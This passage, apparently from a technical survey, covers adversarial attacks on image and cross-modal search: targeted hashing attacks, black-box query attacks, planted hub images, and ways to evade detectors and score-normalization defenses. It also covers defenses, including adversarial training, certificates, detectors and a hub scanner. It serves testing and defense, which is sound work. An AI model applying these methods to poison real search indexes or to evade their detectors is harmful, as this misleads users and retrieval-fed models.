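The system then ranks items by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ. For codes h and h′ of length K, the distance is (K − h · h′) / 2. If two five-bit codes agree in four places, their dot product is 3 and their distance is 1. Most deep hashing models learn from labels or pairs marked as similar, so that pictures of the same class receive nearby codes.

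The Hamming distance between two 64-bit codes can take only 65 values, so a large gallery always contains many ties. A planted item might rank 1st or 500th depending on how the system orders tied items. Testers should record the tie-breaking rule or report the item's best and worst possible ranks.

### Attacking a hash code

Projected gradient descent needs nonzero gradients, but the sign function's gradient is zero everywhere except at zero, where the function jumps. For example, changing an output from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves its sign at +1. The attack therefore needs a smooth substitute. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(αz), which rises from −1 to +1.

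The factor α sets how steep the curve is. For an output of z = 3, the gradient is about 0.01 at α = 1 and about 0.09 at α = 0.1, so a small α makes it easier to flip a bit whose output is far from zero. Bai and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 iterations and then raised it in steps to 1, which brings the substitute closer to the real sign function.

The attack also needs a target code. A single picture of the target class would provide one, but that picture might be unusual for its class. Bai and colleagues instead take several pictures of the class and let their codes vote on each bit. Here is the vote for three five-bit codes:

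| Code | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Picture B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Picture C | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Majority | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The majority code differs from A and B in one bit each and from C in two, a total of 4. If the attacker had aimed at A or B, the total would have been 5, and for C it would have been 6. No code has a lower total than the majority code, because each bit adds to the total independently and the vote picks the value that fewer codes differ from. Bai and colleagues call this the anchor code. It is the binary counterpart of the centroid used to make hubs.

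The complete test has five steps:

1. Choose a target class and compute the codes of several of its pictures (Bai and colleagues used nine).
2. Form the anchor code hₐ by majority vote.
3. Find the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes hₐ · tanh(αf(x + δ)) / K.
4. Replace tanh with the real sign function and compute the altered picture's code.
5. Search with that code and measure how many results belong to the target class.

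For step 5, Bai and colleagues define targeted mean average precision (t-MAP), which is ordinary MAP except that a result counts as correct if it has the attacker's target label instead of the query's own.

### Results of targeted attacks on hashing

These are the results for 64-bit codes with a budget of 0.032, or about 8/255. The last two columns give t-MAP for altered queries.

| Dataset | Unaltered query, own label (MAP) | Unaltered query, target label (t-MAP) | Aimed at one item | Aimed at the majority code |
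|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs | 70.1% | 2.0% | 65.6% | 82.1% |
| NUS-WIDE, photographs | 81.6% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| JHMDB, videos | 45.5% | 6.9% | 44.4% | 66.1% |
| UCF-101, videos | 56.8% | 1.9% | 51.9% | 67.8% |

The altered queries retrieved images from the target class better than genuine queries retrieved images from their own class. The attack targets the hash code closest on average to sampled members of the class, while a genuine image's code may lie at the edge of its class. For a similar reason, adversarial illusions align more closely with their targets than genuine cross-modal pairs align with each other.

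The t-MAP of unaltered queries is an essential baseline. On NUS-WIDE it is 38.7%, probably because many of its photographs have several labels and match the target by chance. An attacked score of 88.8% is therefore a gain of 50 points. The gain on ImageNet is 80 points, even though the attacked score is lower.

The attacker doesn't need much data or time. With three pictures of the target class, the attack's t-MAP exceeded the clean MAP on both datasets where Bai and colleagues varied the number of pictures. Running 100 iterations instead of 2,000 still gave a t-MAP of 72.4% on ImageNet. The attack also partly worked on classes that weren't in the hashing model's training data, with a t-MAP of 52.2% for nine pictures.

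### Hashing across modalities

In cross-modal hashing, separate encoders give images and texts codes of the same length, so a sentence can retrieve a picture. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021), which trains a network to generate altered queries, cites earlier work on adversarial examples for cross-modal learning. The majority vote applies here with the same mathematics. To make an image appear in text searches for a subject, a tester can take the vote over the codes of sentences about that subject, then alter the image so that its code moves toward the result. Images that retrieve the wrong text need a separate test, in which the tester takes the vote over the codes of those texts.

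A binary space can also have a version of the modality gap. Suppose 8 of 64 bits are always +1 for images and −1 for texts. Every genuine image is then at least 8 bits from every sentence, and an altered image that reverses those bits gains an 8-bit advantage over all genuine images. An operator can check for this by comparing each bit's average over a sample of images with its average over a sample of texts.

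In tests without hashing, *Robustness in Both Domains* found that changing one or two characters of a text query also lowered the retrieval performance of ordinary CLIP models on MS COCO. Models with a robust text encoder resisted these changes and performed only slightly worse on unaltered queries.

### Attacks that see only the list of results

A public search engine may return only an ordered list of pictures, without embeddings or scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *QAIR* that this list is enough for an untargeted attack. Their attack succeeds if none of the original top K results remains in the new top K.

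Simply checking for success would give the attacker no guidance until the last original result had gone. QAIR therefore gives the result at position i a weight

ωᵢ = (2^(K−i) − 1) / Σⱼ (2^(K−j) − 1)

and adds up, for every original result still in the list, its old weight times the weight of its new position. With K = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An unchanged list has a loss of 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63. If the first result falls to second place and the others disappear, the loss is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

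The formula as written gives the last position no weight, so the loss can reach zero while an original result is still in that position. A tester should check the overlap directly before counting a success.

The attack changes the picture slightly, queries the system again and uses the change in the loss to choose the next step. Good directions for these changes come from a surrogate encoder trained on the system's search results. Each returned list shows which pictures the system ranks closer to the query, and some of the returned pictures serve as new queries. Li and colleagues collected enough lists to train the surrogate in 1,111 queries, with up to 1,000 results per list. They allowed at most 200 queries per attacked picture, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

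| Measure | Birds (CUB-200) | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 69% | 90% | 92% |
| Average queries, failures included | 93 | 35 | 35 |
| Success without the surrogate or rank weights | 1% | 48% | 31% |
| R@1 before the attack | 61% | 72% | 64% |
| R@1 after the attack | 16% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The query averages leave out the 1,111 queries needed for the surrogate. Spread over the 250 product pictures, these add fewer than 5 per picture, but an attacker with a single picture needs more than 1,100 in total. That is still far fewer than most of the alternatives need. An older method that used only success or failure did slightly better on clothes, at 95%, but took 3,017 queries on average.

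A low success rate can also accompany a large drop in R@1. Against one bird-search model, QAIR removed all the original results for only 27% of the pictures, yet R@1 fell from 66% to 12%. An attack can also succeed without reducing R@1 much, since a list can change completely and still contain relevant pictures. Li and colleagues note that the attack may fail when the gallery holds many relevant pictures, because others can replace those it removes.

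In 2021 they also tested the attack on a commercial visual search engine with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and they report a 98% success rate with an average of 33 queries. A live system's results can change for reasons unrelated to the attack, so anyone repeating the test on their own system should submit each photograph twice unaltered, and once with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation, to measure how often the results change without an attack.

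Hiding scores therefore does not prevent the attack on its own. Returning fewer results per query would give an attacker less data for training a surrogate model, and limiting queries would slow data collection. However, 1,111 queries spread over several accounts would be hard to notice.

### Adversarial training for hashing

Adversarial training for hashing needs a code toward which it can pull the altered pictures. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, extend the majority vote by letting unrelated pictures vote against:

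b* = sign( Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ⁺ − Σⱼ wⱼbⱼ⁻ )

Here bᵢ⁺ are the codes of related pictures, bⱼ⁻ are those of unrelated ones, and the weights balance the sizes of the two groups. In the five-bit example, bit 1 was +1 for two of the three pictures. If it were also +1 for every unrelated picture, the new rule would give −1, because that value better separates the class from the rest.

Training then alternates between two steps. The first alters each picture to move its code as far as possible from this center code, and the second adjusts the network to bring that code back. Wang and colleagues report that CgAT improved on the previous best defense by an average of 18.6% on FLICKR-25K, 12.4% on NUS-WIDE and 11.6% on MS COCO. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) alternates the same two steps with a similar target, called a mainstay code.

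An operator can't judge how well search works during an attack from one defense's improvement over another. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) gives both scores for its own adversarially trained models on NUS-WIDE. Each cell shows MAP for the query's own label.

| Attack on the defended model | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
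| None | 70.5% | 68.5% | 62.3% |
| Generator network (ProS-GAN) | 64.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Majority code (Bai and colleagues) | 43.1% | 50.3% | 55.5% |
| The paper's own attack (PgA) | 26.7% | 37.7% | 49.7% |

The strongest attack, PgA, caused a drop of 13 points at 64 bits and 44 at 16 bits, even though the models had been trained on pictures altered by PgA, which should have hardened them against it in particular. A tester who had used only the generator network would have concluded that the 64-bit model was immune.

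In the defended models, longer codes resisted attacks better but had lower clean scores. In Bai and colleagues' undefended models, longer codes raised the clean score on the same dataset, from 76.9% at 16 bits to 81.6% at 64. Robust training may therefore have caused the drop in the defended models, although the two studies used different models. An operator should choose the code length and the defense together.

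### A certificate for the nearest neighbor

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change a result. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) provides one for image search, but only for the top result. It replaces an image's embedding with the average embedding of many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. This average can't change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

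Let d be the distance from the query to the nearest picture of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest picture of the right class. If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than d/2, the distance to the right picture grows by less than d/2 and the distance to any wrong one shrinks by less than d/2, so the top result still has the right class. Combining this with the limit on the averaged embedding's movement gives the certified radius

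r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d / (8F))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, F the greatest possible length of an embedding and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, F = 1 and d = 0.4, the radius is about 0.025.

This radius is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it isn't comparable with a per-pixel budget. In a 224 by 224 color image, changing every value by only 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.52, about 60 times the certified radius in the example. The margin d can't exceed 2F, so the radius can't exceed 1.35σ. Certifying protection against a change of 1/255 in every value would need noise with a standard deviation above 1.1, more than the full range from black to white. The method therefore can't certify protection against the usual illusions, which have a per-pixel budget of 16/255.

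The certificate also assumes that the gallery is unaltered, so it doesn't cover a planted item. It takes a lot of computation, too. Wu and colleagues' error bound requires almost 15,000 noisy copies of each picture to estimate a 1,024-number embedding of length at most 1 to within 0.05, with a 0.1% chance of error. Fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would then be weaker.

### Detectors for altered queries

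A detector leaves the encoder unchanged and rejects suspicious queries. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) combines three criteria for hashing systems: Hamming distance, quantization loss and the effect of denoising. Quantization loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the +1 or −1 that replaces them. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.95 both become +1, but 0.1 has a much larger loss, and a small change could make it negative.

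An attack that satisfies one criterion may violate another, so using all three makes evasion harder. On four datasets, the combination improved detection rates by 2% to 23%. A tester still has to measure how many genuine queries the combined detector rejects, and then add all three criteria to the attack's loss. An adaptive attack can easily include the first two because they need only the code and the network's outputs, which a white-box attack already optimizes.

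### From small hashing datasets to current search

*DiffHash* attacks hashing models with targeted queries made by a text-guided diffusion model. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) instead poisons the training data. A detector that looks only for perturbed queries offers little protection against this, so an operator who trains a hashing model on public uploads should also test how a few planted training images affect retrieval.

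The older scores carry over poorly to current systems. Bai and colleagues used VGG-11, a network from 2014, and the ImageNet version was trained on only 100 classes. A result counted as correct if it had the right label, whereas a shopper usually wants one particular product. Small datasets also understate how much defenses reduce retrieval accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' defense reduced R@1 by 0.8 percentage points on handwritten digits but by 16.7 points on product photographs. They also found that models trained on harder datasets were easier to attack, and suspect the same is true of real applications.

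The geometry carries over better. Suppose a system shortens ImageBind embeddings with random hyperplanes, a standard form of locality-sensitive hashing. The chance that two vectors receive different values for a bit is then their angle divided by 180 degrees. With the similarities from the illusion tests and 64-bit codes, the expected distances are:

| Pair | Angle | Expected differing bits |
|---|---|---|
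| Photograph and a random label | 85° | 30 |
| Photograph and its own label | 73° | 26 |
| Illusion at 16/255 and its target | 17° | 6 |

These distances vary by about 4 bits by chance, which is enough to make true matches hard to tell from random ones but not enough to hide the illusion. Shortening the embeddings this way would therefore hurt genuine search more than it would hurt the attack. Learned codes may behave differently, so an operator should test the same illusions before and after compression.

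For defense, a current system can start from a robust version of a large pretrained encoder instead of training a small ranking model. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO, a family of encoders trained only on images, with FARE and TeCoA at 4/255. Although robust training usually lowers accuracy, the robust versions were better than the originals at matching people's judgments of which pictures look alike. That is encouraging for finding similar-looking pictures, but finding the same product or building is a different task, and an operator would have to measure clean R@1 on it before replacing the encoder.

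## Adjusting similarity scores to suppress hubs

Robust training changes the encoder, so the operator has to embed the whole gallery again. Another defense requires less computation because it keeps the existing embeddings and changes only the ranking. The search system compares every gallery item with a stored sample of queries and lowers the scores of items that are close to most of those queries, as hubs are. Researchers developed these corrections to make search more accurate when hubs occur naturally. They work much less well against hubs planted to match queries about one subject.

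### The main formulas

Let s(q, g) be the similarity between a query q and a gallery item g, and let b₁ to b_N be the stored queries, known as the querybank. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) replaces the similarity with

score(q, g) = 2s(q, g) − r(q) − r(g)

where r(g) is the item's average similarity to the K bank queries nearest to it, and r(q) is the query's average similarity to its K nearest gallery items. Within one search r(q) is the same for every item, so only r(g) affects the ranking.

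The inverted softmax uses the whole bank:

score(q, g) = exp(β s(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β s(bᵢ, g))

The factor β sets how much the most similar bank queries dominate the sum. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, point out that this gives the same order as ranking by

s(q, g) − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β s(bᵢ, g))

The inverted softmax therefore subtracts a fixed amount from each item's similarity, and a system can compute that amount in advance.

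Both methods come from research on translating words between languages. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) brought them into one framework for cross-modal search and added a more cautious version, the dynamic inverted softmax. It lists the items that rank first for at least one bank query (the activation set). If the top result for a user's query is in this set, the system applies the inverted softmax to all items. Otherwise it keeps the original ranking.

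### A worked example

Suppose the bank holds three queries and the gallery holds two ordinary photographs and a hub:

| Query | Dog photograph | Car photograph | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: "a dog in a park" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Bank: "a parked car" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Bank: "a plate of pasta" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| User: "a dog catching a ball" | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

By similarity alone, the hub wins the user's search with 0.39. It also ranks first for every bank query, so it is in the activation set and the correction applies. With β = 20, the calculation is:

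| Step | Dog photograph | Car photograph | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exp(20s) over the bank | 407 | 407 | 8,943 |
| exp(20s) for the user's query | 602 | 2.7 | 2,441 |
| Score | 1.48 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The dog photograph now ranks first. But if the bank has no dog query and the hub is aimed only at dogs, the hub is no closer to cars and pasta than the dog photograph is. The two images then have the same sum, and the hub still ranks above the photograph.

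### Adding a bank of gallery items

Wang, Jian and Xue (2023), in *Balance Act*, add a second bank of stored items g′ⱼ from the gallery's own modality. Their dual inverted softmax multiplies two scores:

score(q, g) = [exp(β₁ s(q, g)) / Σⱼ exp(β₁ s(g, g′ⱼ))] × [exp(β₂ s(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β₂ s(bᵢ, g))]

They argue that hubs are close to data from both modalities, because an item near the center of its own modality is also likely to be closer to the other one. This is reasonable for natural hubs but doubtful for adversarial ones. An attacker moves an image toward the mean of the texts. In a space with a modality gap, this probably moves it away from other images, and the gallery bank would then penalize genuine images more than the hub. An operator considering this method should first measure a test hub's average similarity to ordinary gallery images.

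Pan and colleagues balance queries as well as gallery items, using a procedure called Sinkhorn normalization:

1. Compute exp(s/τ) for every bank query and gallery item, where τ = 1/β, and arrange the values with queries as rows and items as columns.
2. Rescale each row so that all rows have the same total.
3. Rescale each column so that all columns have the same total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both conditions hold.

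The system ranks items by s(q, gⱼ) + τ log vⱼ, where vⱼ is the total rescaling factor for column j. The inverted softmax corresponds to balancing only the columns. The dual-bank version of Sinkhorn normalization adds stored gallery-type items as extra columns, so that the columns as a whole match the bank's queries better. This version never compares images with images, so it avoids the problem just described.

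### Results against planted hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested the dynamic inverted softmax on MS COCO with ImageBind, using its default settings. The attacker made the hubs without taking the defense into account, and the system recomputed its corrections after each hub arrived.

| Hub | Queries | R@1, no defense | R@1, defended | R@10, no defense | R@10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
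| Word-based | Intended | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Word-based | Unrelated | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Cluster-based | Intended | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

The defense works well against universal hubs. The median rank of the hub went from 1 to about 700, and R@1 for the correct image recovered from 10.9% to 49.7%. But the hub still reached the top ten for about 3,050 of the 25,000 captions, which matters if a system passes ten items to a language model.

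The activation set probably explains these remaining cases. Before the defense, the hub was in the top ten without ranking first for 13.9% of captions. If the top-ranked image in one of those searches isn't in the activation set, the system keeps the original ranking, so the hub stays in the top ten. The plain inverted softmax would correct those searches too, but it is riskier when the bank is a poor match for the gallery.

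The word-based hubs lost only a fifth of their first places, and the cluster-based hubs lost less than a twentieth. However, the defense reduced the number of unrelated caption searches that cluster-based hubs captured from about 2,150 to about 25, roughly the size of one cluster. This greatly reduces the total harm but also makes the hub harder to find by counting how often each item ranks first. An attacker could try to regain wide coverage by planting one such hub for each subject.

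### Why hubs aimed at one subject survive

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the queries in the bank, which represent typical searches and not the attacker's subject. The formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of bank queries that concern the hub's subject. If those queries resemble the ones users send, the hub's average corrected score on its subject can't exceed

ln(1/p) / β

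when the correction uses the bank's average in place of its sum, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With β = 20, the limits are:

| Share of the bank about the subject | Highest average corrected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 |

A universal hub has a limit of zero because every query in the bank is on target. A hub aimed at one of the 1,000 clusters, or about 0.1% of the captions, has a limit of 0.35. That is higher than the average similarity of a true match in ImageBind (0.31), even before the true match's own correction.

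Enlarging the bank therefore doesn't lower the limit if the mix of subjects stays the same, because p doesn't change. Adding queries about one subject lowers it, but the subjects can't all have a large share of one bank. Using a separate bank for each subject would avoid this conflict, and an operator can do the same when scanning an index by subject.

Raising β from 20 to 57 also lowers the limit for a 0.1% share from 0.35 to 0.12. Bogolin and colleagues found that 20 worked best for a video-search model. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the inverted softmax was most accurate at about 57 with the test queries as the bank and 67 with a separate bank. The default may therefore be a weak setting for CLIP-style encoders, but a higher β also gives genuine images larger corrections, so testers should repeat the experiment at several values to measure the net effect.

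### Choosing the bank

A modest query bank is enough to improve ordinary accuracy. On MSR-VTT, Bogolin and colleagues raised R@1 from 14.9% to 17.0% with a bank of 5,000 training captions and to 17.3% with 60,000. Using the test captions as the bank gave 17.5%, so the bank can be built without knowing users' queries in advance.

The source of the queries matters much more. Each bank in this table has 5,000 queries, and the cells give R@1 for genuine items, where the system without a bank scores 14.9%:

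| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Similar video captions (MSVD) | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Audio descriptions of films (LSMDC) | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Same dataset, chosen to retrieve few different videos | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the gallery, so they revealed poorly which videos were hubs. The dynamic version avoided the losses because it left most rankings alone, so unchanged accuracy does not show that the defense is active. An operator should record how many bank queries lead to different top results and the share of real searches that the correction applies to.

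Zhang and colleagues describe their bank only as typical user queries and don't give its size or mix of subjects. Anyone repeating the test should report both, along with p for each attacked subject.

A system that accepts both text and image queries needs a separate bank for each type. If every caption's similarities equalled ImageBind's averages, a bank of captions would lower a universal hub's score by about 0.38 more than an ordinary image's. In a bank that is half captions and half images, the difference would shrink to about 0.10 at β = 20, because ordinary images are close to the image queries and so also receive a large correction.

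### When to recompute the corrections

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a diligent defense, which recomputes the corrections after every change to the gallery, from a lazy one, which recomputes them periodically. They tested the diligent version but call it too resource-intensive for large systems. Under the lazy version, a new hub isn't in the activation set until the next update, so until then it ranks as if there were no defense. If the operator updates weekly, a hub that arrives at a random time goes uncorrected for three and a half days on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can upload a new hub right after each update and get the full week every time.

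A missing correction can even help the new item. Zhang and colleagues treat its similarities to the bank as zero, so each bank query adds exp(0) = 1 to its sum. An ordinary ImageBind photograph has a slightly positive average similarity to captions, so it has a larger sum, which lowers its score more. The new item therefore has an advantage over the old ones in searches where the correction applies.

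The diligent defense need not take as much computation as they suggest. With the inverted softmax, an item's correction depends only on that item and the bank, so when an image arrives, the system can compare it with the bank without recomputing anything for the rest of the gallery. For 60,000 bank queries and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, this takes about 61 million multiplications, a small task for an ordinary processor. To update the activation set, the system can store the current top item and its score for each bank query, then check whether the new image scores higher for any query. The operator can then keep an upload out of search results until its correction is ready, so an attacker can't exploit the delay.

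A change to the bank still requires a full recomputation, which takes 60 billion comparisons for a million items and 60,000 queries. Sinkhorn normalization is also harder to keep current, because each new item changes the factors of all the others. The system could approximate the update by keeping the query factors from the last full run and computing only the new item's factor.

### The cheaper variant

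Zhang and colleagues also attacked a faster method, nearest neighbor normalization, which Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*. It subtracts a multiple α of the item's average similarity to its k nearest bank queries:

score(q, g) = s(q, g) − α · (average of s(b, g) over the k nearest b)

With α = ½ and k = K, this produces the same ranking as CSLS. A vector index can find the nearest bank queries without comparing each item with the whole bank. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, using an index for both the corrections and the searches was over 100 times faster than exhaustive search and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

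Against this variant, the same universal hubs had an R@1 of 3.3% and an R@10 of 45.2%. They ranked first for about 825 captions, eight times as many as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the nearest bank queries and the queries that users actually send. Another likely reason is that the average over a few neighbors depends only on how close those neighbors are, not on how many other queries are almost as close. Suppose an ordinary photograph has an average similarity of 0.35 to its nearest bank queries and a hub has 0.45. With α = 1, the hub's penalty is only 0.10 larger, even if it is also close to thousands of queries that the photograph doesn't match.

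Operators who compute corrections at upload have less need for this saving. The fast method also appends the correction to each item's vector as an extra number and appends −1 to the query's vector, so that their dot product is the corrected score. This works equally well with the plain inverted softmax. An existing vector database can then rank by the corrected score, provided that it uses dot products and doesn't rescale the extended vectors to length 1. The dynamic version can't be done in a single search of this kind, because it has to check the original top result before deciding whether to correct.

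### Effects on ordinary searches

Unlike most defenses, score correction usually makes clean retrieval more accurate. In the ImageBind test, R@1 for the correct image rose from 48.4% to 49.9% when there was no planted hub. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned two methods and compared them on text-to-image search in MS COCO:

| Model | No correction | Dual inverted softmax | Nearest neighbor, COCO bank | Nearest neighbor, Flickr30k bank |
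|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| SigLIP | 47.2% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| BEiT-3 Large, fine-tuned on COCO | 63.8% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 63.8% |

The gain was largest for the weakest model and almost disappeared for the one fine-tuned on the same dataset. Some combinations lost accuracy. For example, the dual inverted softmax lowered R@1 by 1.4 points for a BEiT-3 model fine-tuned and tested on Flickr30k. With CLIP on MS COCO, the strongest natural hub ranked first for 162 captions before nearest neighbor normalization and for 48 after it.

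Pan and colleagues got their largest gains by using all the test queries as the bank, which a live system can't do. With that bank, Sinkhorn normalization raised CLIP's R@1 on Flickr30k from 58.8% to 69.3%. With a bank of training captions, it reached 66.3%, and the dual-bank version reached 67.1%, compared with 65.1% for the inverted softmax. On MSR-VTT, the dual-bank version gained only 1.3 points over no correction, and single-bank Sinkhorn normalization did slightly worse than the inverted softmax. Sinkhorn normalization also needs a large bank, and the inverted softmax did better with small ones. These differences are too small to determine which method an operator mainly worried about attacks should choose, and Pan and colleagues tested only natural hubs.

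### Training an encoder to produce fewer hubs

Corrections after training depend on a sample of queries, which can become outdated. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, therefore reduce hubness while training the encoder. They also object to penalizing every hub, since some items are near many queries because they are relevant to them. Their method keeps a memory of recent embeddings and measures an item's centrality, its average similarity to that memory. Training then combines three changes:

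1. Pairs that contain a central item count more in the contrastive loss.
2. For each query, the loss subtracts centrality from the similarity of nearby items when it decides which of them to pull closer. Relevant neighbors move toward the query, and items that are close to everything move away.
3. A further term pushes all items toward equal chances of retrieval, with the same balance between rows and columns as in Sinkhorn normalization. This helps items that searches almost never return.

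Lin and colleagues report better retrieval on seven benchmarks and good results on unfamiliar data. These results aren't evidence that the training protects against planted hubs, because an attacker computes the perturbation on the finished weights and can aim at the center of the queries in the new space. The training would weaken a universal hub if it lowered the average similarity between queries, because that average limits how close one item can be to all of them. A tester can measure the average before and after training, then make new hubs using the retrained encoder.

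### Testing the correction with an adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, and the papers that introduced the corrections evaluate them on natural hubs. Bogolin and colleagues test a badly chosen bank, but not a planted item.

An adaptive test on one's own system is straightforward to set up, because the plain inverted softmax is differentiable. The optimization maximizes the corrected score directly:

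cos(f(x + δ), c) − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β cos(f(x + δ), bᵢ))

where c is the centroid of the targeted queries and δ stays within the usual budget. For a universal hub, the two terms conflict if the bank represents the targeted queries well. For a hub aimed at one subject they conflict much less, since the optimization can reduce the similarity to unrelated bank queries at little cost to the target.

The dynamic version needs a second test in which the attacker also designs the hub not to rank first for any bank query. If this works, the hub stays out of the activation set, and the system leaves the ranking unchanged whenever the hub comes first. In both tests, the attacker and defender should use different banks drawn from the same source. A further run in which the attacker has the defender's exact bank gives the worst case, and the difference between the two runs shows how much the defense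 depends on keeping the bank secret.

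## Scanning an index for planted hubs

Score normalization lowers a hub's rank but leaves the item in the index. A scanner tries to find the item so that an operator can examine and remove it. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner. Four of its five developers work at Cisco, which uses the research in its commercial AI Defense product, according to the announcement by Chang, Habler and Narajala.

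### How the scanner scores each item

The scan has five steps:

1. Sample queries. The tests used 10,000, half of them embeddings of randomly chosen items and half the centers of clusters of items. An operator can add real user queries.
2. Retrieve the 20 nearest items for each query.
3. Add up each item's hits, giving more weight to high ranks and small distances. This produces the item's hub rate.
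4. Compute several signals and add them with fixed weights.
5. Label the top 1% of items HIGH and the next 1% MEDIUM.

The main signal is a robust z-score. In its usual form, for an item with hub rate h,

z = (h − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where m is the median hub rate and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median of |h − m|. Suppose five items have hub rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 50%. The hub inflates the mean and standard deviation so much that its ordinary z-score is only 2.0. The median is 2% and the MAD is 1%, so its robust z-score is 32.

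The second signal, cluster spread, measures whether an item's hits come from many subjects. The scanner divides the queries into n clusters and computes the normalized entropy

s = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of the item's hits that come from cluster i. Here is an example with four clusters:

| Item | Beaches | Cars | Food | Sport | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a beach | 18 hits | 2 hits | 0 hits | 0 hits | 0.23 |
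| Hub | 60 hits | 50 hits | 50 hits | 40 hits | 0.99 |

For the photograph, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.325, and dividing by log 4 (1.386) gives a score of 0.23. An item with only one hit in each cluster would score 1, so a high score is weak evidence of a planted hub unless the item also has many hits.

The stability signal is an item's average number of hits after the scanner adds random noise to the queries, divided by its hits without noise. The scanner computes it only for the 200 items with the highest hub scores.

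To find hubs aimed at one subject, the scanner groups queries by metadata or clustering and computes a z-score within each group. It also measures concentration with the Gini coefficient,

G = (n + 1 − 2 Σⱼ Cⱼ) / n

where n is the number of subjects and Cⱼ is the share of the item's total hub rate that comes from its j weakest subjects. If the four clusters above hold equally many queries, G is 0.70 for the beach photograph and 0.08 for the hub. An ordinary specialized item is thus almost as concentrated as possible (the maximum for four subjects is 0.75), and only a high rate within the subject makes it suspicious.

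For mixed collections, the scanner also counts hits in which the query and the item have different modalities, divides that count by the number of searches, and computes another z-score. If the gallery holds only images and the scanner samples its queries from the gallery, no such hits can occur.

The default weights are 1.0 for the main z-score, 0.5 each for the subject and cross-modal signals, 0.3 for cluster spread and 0.2 for stability. The scanner can first rescale every signal to between 0 and 1, in which case no item can score above 2.5. Habler and colleagues report scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs, so they can't have rescaled every signal. Without rescaling, the z-score dominates and cluster spread adds at most 0.3. A tester should record the rescaling setting with the results.

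### What the developers' tests established

Habler and colleagues planted 25 hubs in three small collections and then scanned for them. They used CLIP for the images and a Qwen3 text encoder for FiQA, a collection of financial texts.

| Collection | Items | Hubs planted | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
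| MS COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| MS COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| FiQA | 5,005 | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 |

The percentages are alert budgets, the share of the index that a person reviews. The reported recall is therefore 90% at a budget of 0.2% and 100% at 0.4%. These rates are imprecise because there are so few hubs. Finding nine out of ten hubs is compatible with a true recall from about 55% to almost 100%.

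The planted hubs were also probably easier to find than hubs from a real attack would be. Habler and colleagues optimized the embedding directly, so their hubs could lie exactly at the centroid of the targeted queries. Zhang and colleagues altered images instead, and the embeddings of those images only came close to the centroid.

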